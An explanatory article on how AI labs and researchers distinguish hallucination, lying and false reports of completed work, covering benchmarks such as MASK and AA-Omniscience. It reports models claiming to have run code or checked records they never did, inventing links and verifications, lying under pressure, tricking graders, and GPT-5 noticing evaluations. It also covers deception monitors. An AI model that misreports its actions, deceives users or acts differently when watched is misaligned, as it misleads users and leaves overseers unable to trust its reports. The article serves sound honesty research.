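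At least one widely used leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has added AA-Omniscience to its score. The index combined ten other tests when AA-Omniscience appeared. According to Raschka, who writes about language models, AA-Omniscience makes up 15 percent of the total in version 5.0, with 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for avoiding hallucinations. This weighting favors accuracy but still discourages wild guesses. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, an extra guess would raise the index score only if it had more than a 58 percent chance of being right.

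Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also includes AA-Omniscience among its tests of factuality. But AA-Omniscience is a separate test, and Kalai and colleagues had asked for changes to how established benchmarks such as GPQA and SWE-bench are scored.

### Summaries that the penalty does not check

These penalties apply to answers that are false or that differ from an answer key. They don't depend on whether a summary keeps to its source. AA-Omniscience supplies no documents. Wei and colleagues supplied documents in half of their experiments, but a correct answer earned the point even if it came from the model's memory.

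If a developer scored summaries of the bridge article this way, "Dorn, 58" would earn a point even though the article doesn't give her age, and a summary that repeated the article's claim that the bridge "costs 4 million" would lose one. The penalty might discourage "the council rejected it", but only if the model had some doubt about its reading of the article. According to CodingFleet, Claude Opus 4.7 is good at admitting ignorance but fabricates more than most competitors when it summarizes, which suggests that a model can have the first ability without being good at summarizing faithfully.

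A penalty can discourage unsupported additions only if it depends on the source. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal work test that Artificial Analysis also runs, compares everything a model writes with the task's documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

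## Fabrication, lying and false reports of completed work

A model that abstains whenever it is unsure can still write falsehoods when it has the correct answer. Suppose a model gives Mayor Dorn's age as 58 whenever asked, but writes "63", which isn't a guess, in a leaflet for an opponent who wants her to seem older. Alignment researchers call a statement a *lie* if it conflicts with what the model represents as true and is meant to be believed. A *fabrication* can come from a model that has no answer.

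To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare the statement with the model's knowledge. They can, for example, ask the model for Dorn's age several times in neutral wording and see whether the answers agree.

| Answers to the neutral question | The model prints "Dorn, 63" | The model prints "Dorn, 58" |
|---|---|---|
| always 58 | contradicts its own answer | honest and true |
| always 63 | honest mistake | true, but contradicts its own answer |
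| a different age each time | fabrication | lucky guess |

The city's records show only that 63 is wrong and 58 is right, so checking against them gives the same verdict for every row in a column. The newspaper article gives no age, so it supports neither number. Neither check distinguishes between the rows.

The answer "63" isn't a lie in this sense if the model has no settled answer for it to contradict. It still misleads the reader about how reliable it is, which is why Anthropic's broad 2021 definition of honesty also required calibration.

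### A test that applies pressure

OpenAI's researchers chose not to measure honesty in 2022 because they couldn't infer a model's beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer them from behavior. They define a belief B as the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France, for example, should also direct a traveler to Paris when asked for the way to the capital. Lying is then making a statement S, where

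S ≠ B,

with the intent that someone believe S. Inaccuracy is a separate fault, in which B itself is false.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps.

1. The model receives a prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state something false. For the bridge, the prompt might make the model the mayor's press officer and ask it to defend the claim that the bridge cost only 4 million euros.
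2. The model answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. A second model extracts the value that each answer commits to, and a program compares the values. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs go into separate categories and don't count as lies.

A later paper that uses the benchmark, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), lists six kinds of pressure. In one, the model is given private facts and is encouraged to tell the user a false story. In another, it has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. In a third, it gets a chance to stand by a falsehood it has already produced.

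Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 percent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 percent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent. No model was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27 percent. The published honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so it counts these cases the same as honest answers.

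The researchers compared the scores of 27 of the models with the computing power used to train them. Accuracy rose strongly with computing power (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The fall may partly reflect the method, which counts a model as lying only when it contradicts a consistent belief. Smaller models give consistent answers less often, so the method may count fewer of their statements as lies. The results do support the researchers' more modest conclusion that greater scale made models more accurate but not more honest.

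This is partly why truthfulness scores are a poor measure of honesty. Larger models at first tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, but that trend later reversed. A developer could mistake the improvement for growing honesty when the models had only learned more facts.

MASK's definition of lying requires intent, but the benchmark doesn't check for it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios. Often the user wants the false statement, and it would deceive the readers of a press release or a grant proposal. A model that writes it has behaved well by the standard of doing what the user wants, but MASK counts this as a lie. OpenAI had deliberately let InstructGPT write dishonest text on request.

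Ren and colleagues checked their labels by taking GPT-4o out of its assigned role after it answered and asking it about its previous statement. Its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the model could recognize its statement as false afterward, but weaker evidence about what it was doing when it wrote the statement.

Anthropic has since adopted the benchmark for its own models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. The results come from Anthropic's own tests, but they suggest that honesty under pressure can improve when developers train for it.

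### Claims of work that never happened

MASK tests statements about facts such as poverty rates. A model that uses tools also makes statements about its own actions, for instance that it has run a program or read a file. The research lab Transluce examined such statements in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had no tool for running code in these conversations, but it often claimed to have run some. In one case it claimed to have used a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. In another, a user pointed out that a number it had given as prime was not prime. The model insisted that it had tested the number with a program and blamed a copying error.

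Transluce suggests several causes. If graders can't see whether a model used a tool, they may reward a confident claim that it did. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward the model for admitting that it couldn't solve a problem. In training, where it had a code tool, the model may also have learned to write about running code, and continued to do so without one. Finally, OpenAI's system removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns of the conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model could no longer see that reasoning and may have invented a plausible account.

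Another case gives clearer evidence of what the model had registered. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model's written reasoning included a statement that it couldn't open web addresses, but its answer gave the user plausible, fake links without mentioning this. Early language models also made up web addresses, but without written reasoning that acknowledged the problem.

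An invented example shows how the definitions apply to such reports. A user asks an agent to check the price of Dorn's bridge in the city's records. The lookup fails, but the agent writes: "I checked the city's records. The bridge costs 5 million."

| Standard | Verdict on "I checked the city's records" |
|---|---|
| Support in the source, here the log of the agent's actions | unsupported, because the log shows a failed lookup |
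| Truth about the world | false, although the price is correct |
| What the user wants | a failure, because the user asked for a check |
| What training rewards | a false claim that can pay off if the grader never sees the log |
| The model's own knowledge | a lie if the model registered the failure and wrote the sentence to be believed |

Anyone with the log can apply the first two standards. A fact-checker who looked only at the price would find no error, but the user now believes that someone has confirmed the price.

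The standard based on the model's knowledge requires more evidence. The error message was in the model's input, so the information was available to it, as Dorn's age might not have been. But models also misread their input. InstructGPT, for example, summarized slowing job gains as if they had sped up, which need not have been a lie. The case for a lie is much stronger if the model's reasoning mentions the failed lookup, or if the model answers "no" when asked neutrally whether the lookup worked.

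### How OpenAI and Anthropic classify these cases

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has separate sections on hallucination and deception. The hallucination tests count factual errors. Deception covers responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, and OpenAI gives o3's false claims about its actions as an example. This definition doesn't mention intent, so a mismatch between the response and what the model did is enough to count as deception.

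The tests cover more than that definition suggests. In one, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and counted how many answers were deceptive. If a model confidently describes something that isn't there, researchers who study image captions would call that a hallucination. In its section on deception, OpenAI itself writes that earlier models "would hallucinate information" when a tool was unreliable. The table shows the percentage of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

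| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47 | 17 |
| Web research with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87 | 9 |

The two kinds of failure didn't always decline together. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers fell only from 46 to 40 percent between the same two models. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, where the models could search the web, the share of factual claims containing errors fell by 65 percent. Much of GPT-5's better accuracy in ordinary use may therefore come from searching, but the model also became much more likely to report that a task had failed.

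OpenAI also used a program to check the models' reasoning for signs of deception in conversations representative of real use. It flagged 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. In a separate check on labeled conversations, 81 percent of the program's flags were correct. That figure may be lower in everyday use if deception is rarer there, because more of the flags would then be false alarms.

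OpenAI later added two behaviors to its tests of deception for GPT-5.4: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) classifies user-flagged factual errors as hallucinations, but lists "fabricated facts" among the deceptive behaviors in its alignment section. "Dorn, 63" could fall under either heading. The rate of fabricated facts appeared to rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI suspects that some of the cases were false positives caused by the process that removes personal details from conversations before testing.

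According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, which include invented tool calls and results. If an agent makes up the output of a broken search tool, Anthropic's tests therefore classify this as hallucination, while OpenAI's tests classify it as deception.

Anthropic does use the language of deception for other behavior. dave-engineer.pages.dev's *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic planted fake search results about itself that the user couldn't see. The model sometimes committed what Anthropic called "lying by omission". A summary that leaves something out can be true and fully supported by its source, so it could pass both older standards. It would also pass MASK, which covers only explicit false statements.

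Anthropic has also changed where it reports honesty. It listed honesty tests apart from the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.5, and did the same in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The card for Mythos Preview places honesty and hallucinations inside the alignment assessment, according to *Section 4a* of the same summary.

The companies agree that a wrong fact from memory is a hallucination, but disagree on how to classify an invented tool result. Readers therefore can't compare OpenAI's deception rates with Anthropic's, or conclude from a company's low hallucination rate that its agents report their work accurately.

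### Whether "lying" is the right word

The objection that "hallucination" makes errors sound like lapses is stronger for false reports of completed work. If graders rewarded a model for seeming to have finished its work, the model learned to make such reports in training. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, writing that models may learn during reinforcement learning to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. People who use blunter words want developers to treat false reports as a result of how they trained the model.

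In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses failures that include Claude claiming to watch over pull requests (proposed changes to software) when it wasn't, and fabricating a verification. He writes that most of the failures "seem to be Claude lying, lazy and shortcutting or dropping the ball". Lying is only one of the faults in that list, and a model that loses track of a task may also report it wrongly.

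The main objection to "lying" is that the word implies an intention nobody has shown. Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded sentence more likely whether or not the model represents it as false. A model could learn to end its reports with "all tests passed" because reports that end this way score well, much as an earlier model learned to supply an age because journalists' summaries often do. GPT-5.6 made up research results in some coding work, and OpenAI found that it went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that about 1 in 400 tasks by OpenAI employees included an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It also reports that OpenAI attributes the behavior partly to "overeagerness to complete the task", which doesn't require an intention to deceive.

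The same doubt applies to published rates of lying. Without knowing how lying was defined, a reader can't tell whether the rates describe deception or sloppiness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave models an impossible programming task and reported that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing it 29 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu proposed the word "bullshitting" for chatbots. It suits a model that writes whatever sounds right without having a settled answer, such as one that writes "Dorn, 63" but gives a different age each time. The word fits o1-preview's links less well, because the fact the model needed to answer honestly was already in its reasoning.

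For a model's false claims about its actions, "false report" is the safest term, because a log can show that the claim is false without any theory of the model's mind. "Lie" is reasonable when separate evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or consistent answers to neutral questions, suggests that it had an accurate belief about what it did. Even then, the evidence for that belief is stronger than the evidence for an intention to deceive.

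### Remedies for ignorance and for false reports

If a model doesn't know a fact, developers can supply the fact or train the model to abstain. Neither helps much when a model knows the fact but states something else, and MASK's results suggest that a larger model won't be more honest just because it knows more.

Ren and colleagues tried two ways to reduce lying in small models. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Adjusting the models' internal representations toward those produced by an honesty prompt raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. The models still lied often with either method. Anthropic later compared techniques for improving honesty in models that generate statements they believe to be false, and found that honesty prompts and fine-tuning on general anti-deception examples worked best.

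To reduce false reports of completed work, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on coding problems it couldn't solve, tools that returned errors and requests with essential parts missing, and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't finish. The large improvements over o3 came on tests that closely resemble these tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share it correctly declined rose only from 44 to 53 percent. Training a model to report failed tools honestly may not teach it to recognize gaps in its knowledge.

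A developer can also check reports against the log. If an agent writes that it consulted the city's records, a program can search the log for a successful lookup and reject the report if there is none. This works even if nobody can decide whether the agent lied. The same check belongs in training, because a grader who sees only the final report may reward a convincing false one.

Logs can show that a test ran, but not that the model took the result into account, or how it reached an answer internally. For that, developers depend on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitoring program reads. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives a reason for caution about all such evaluations. In 14 percent of samples, GPT-5's reasoning showed awareness that someone was evaluating its alignment, and Apollo couldn't rule out that the model behaves better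 in tests than in use.
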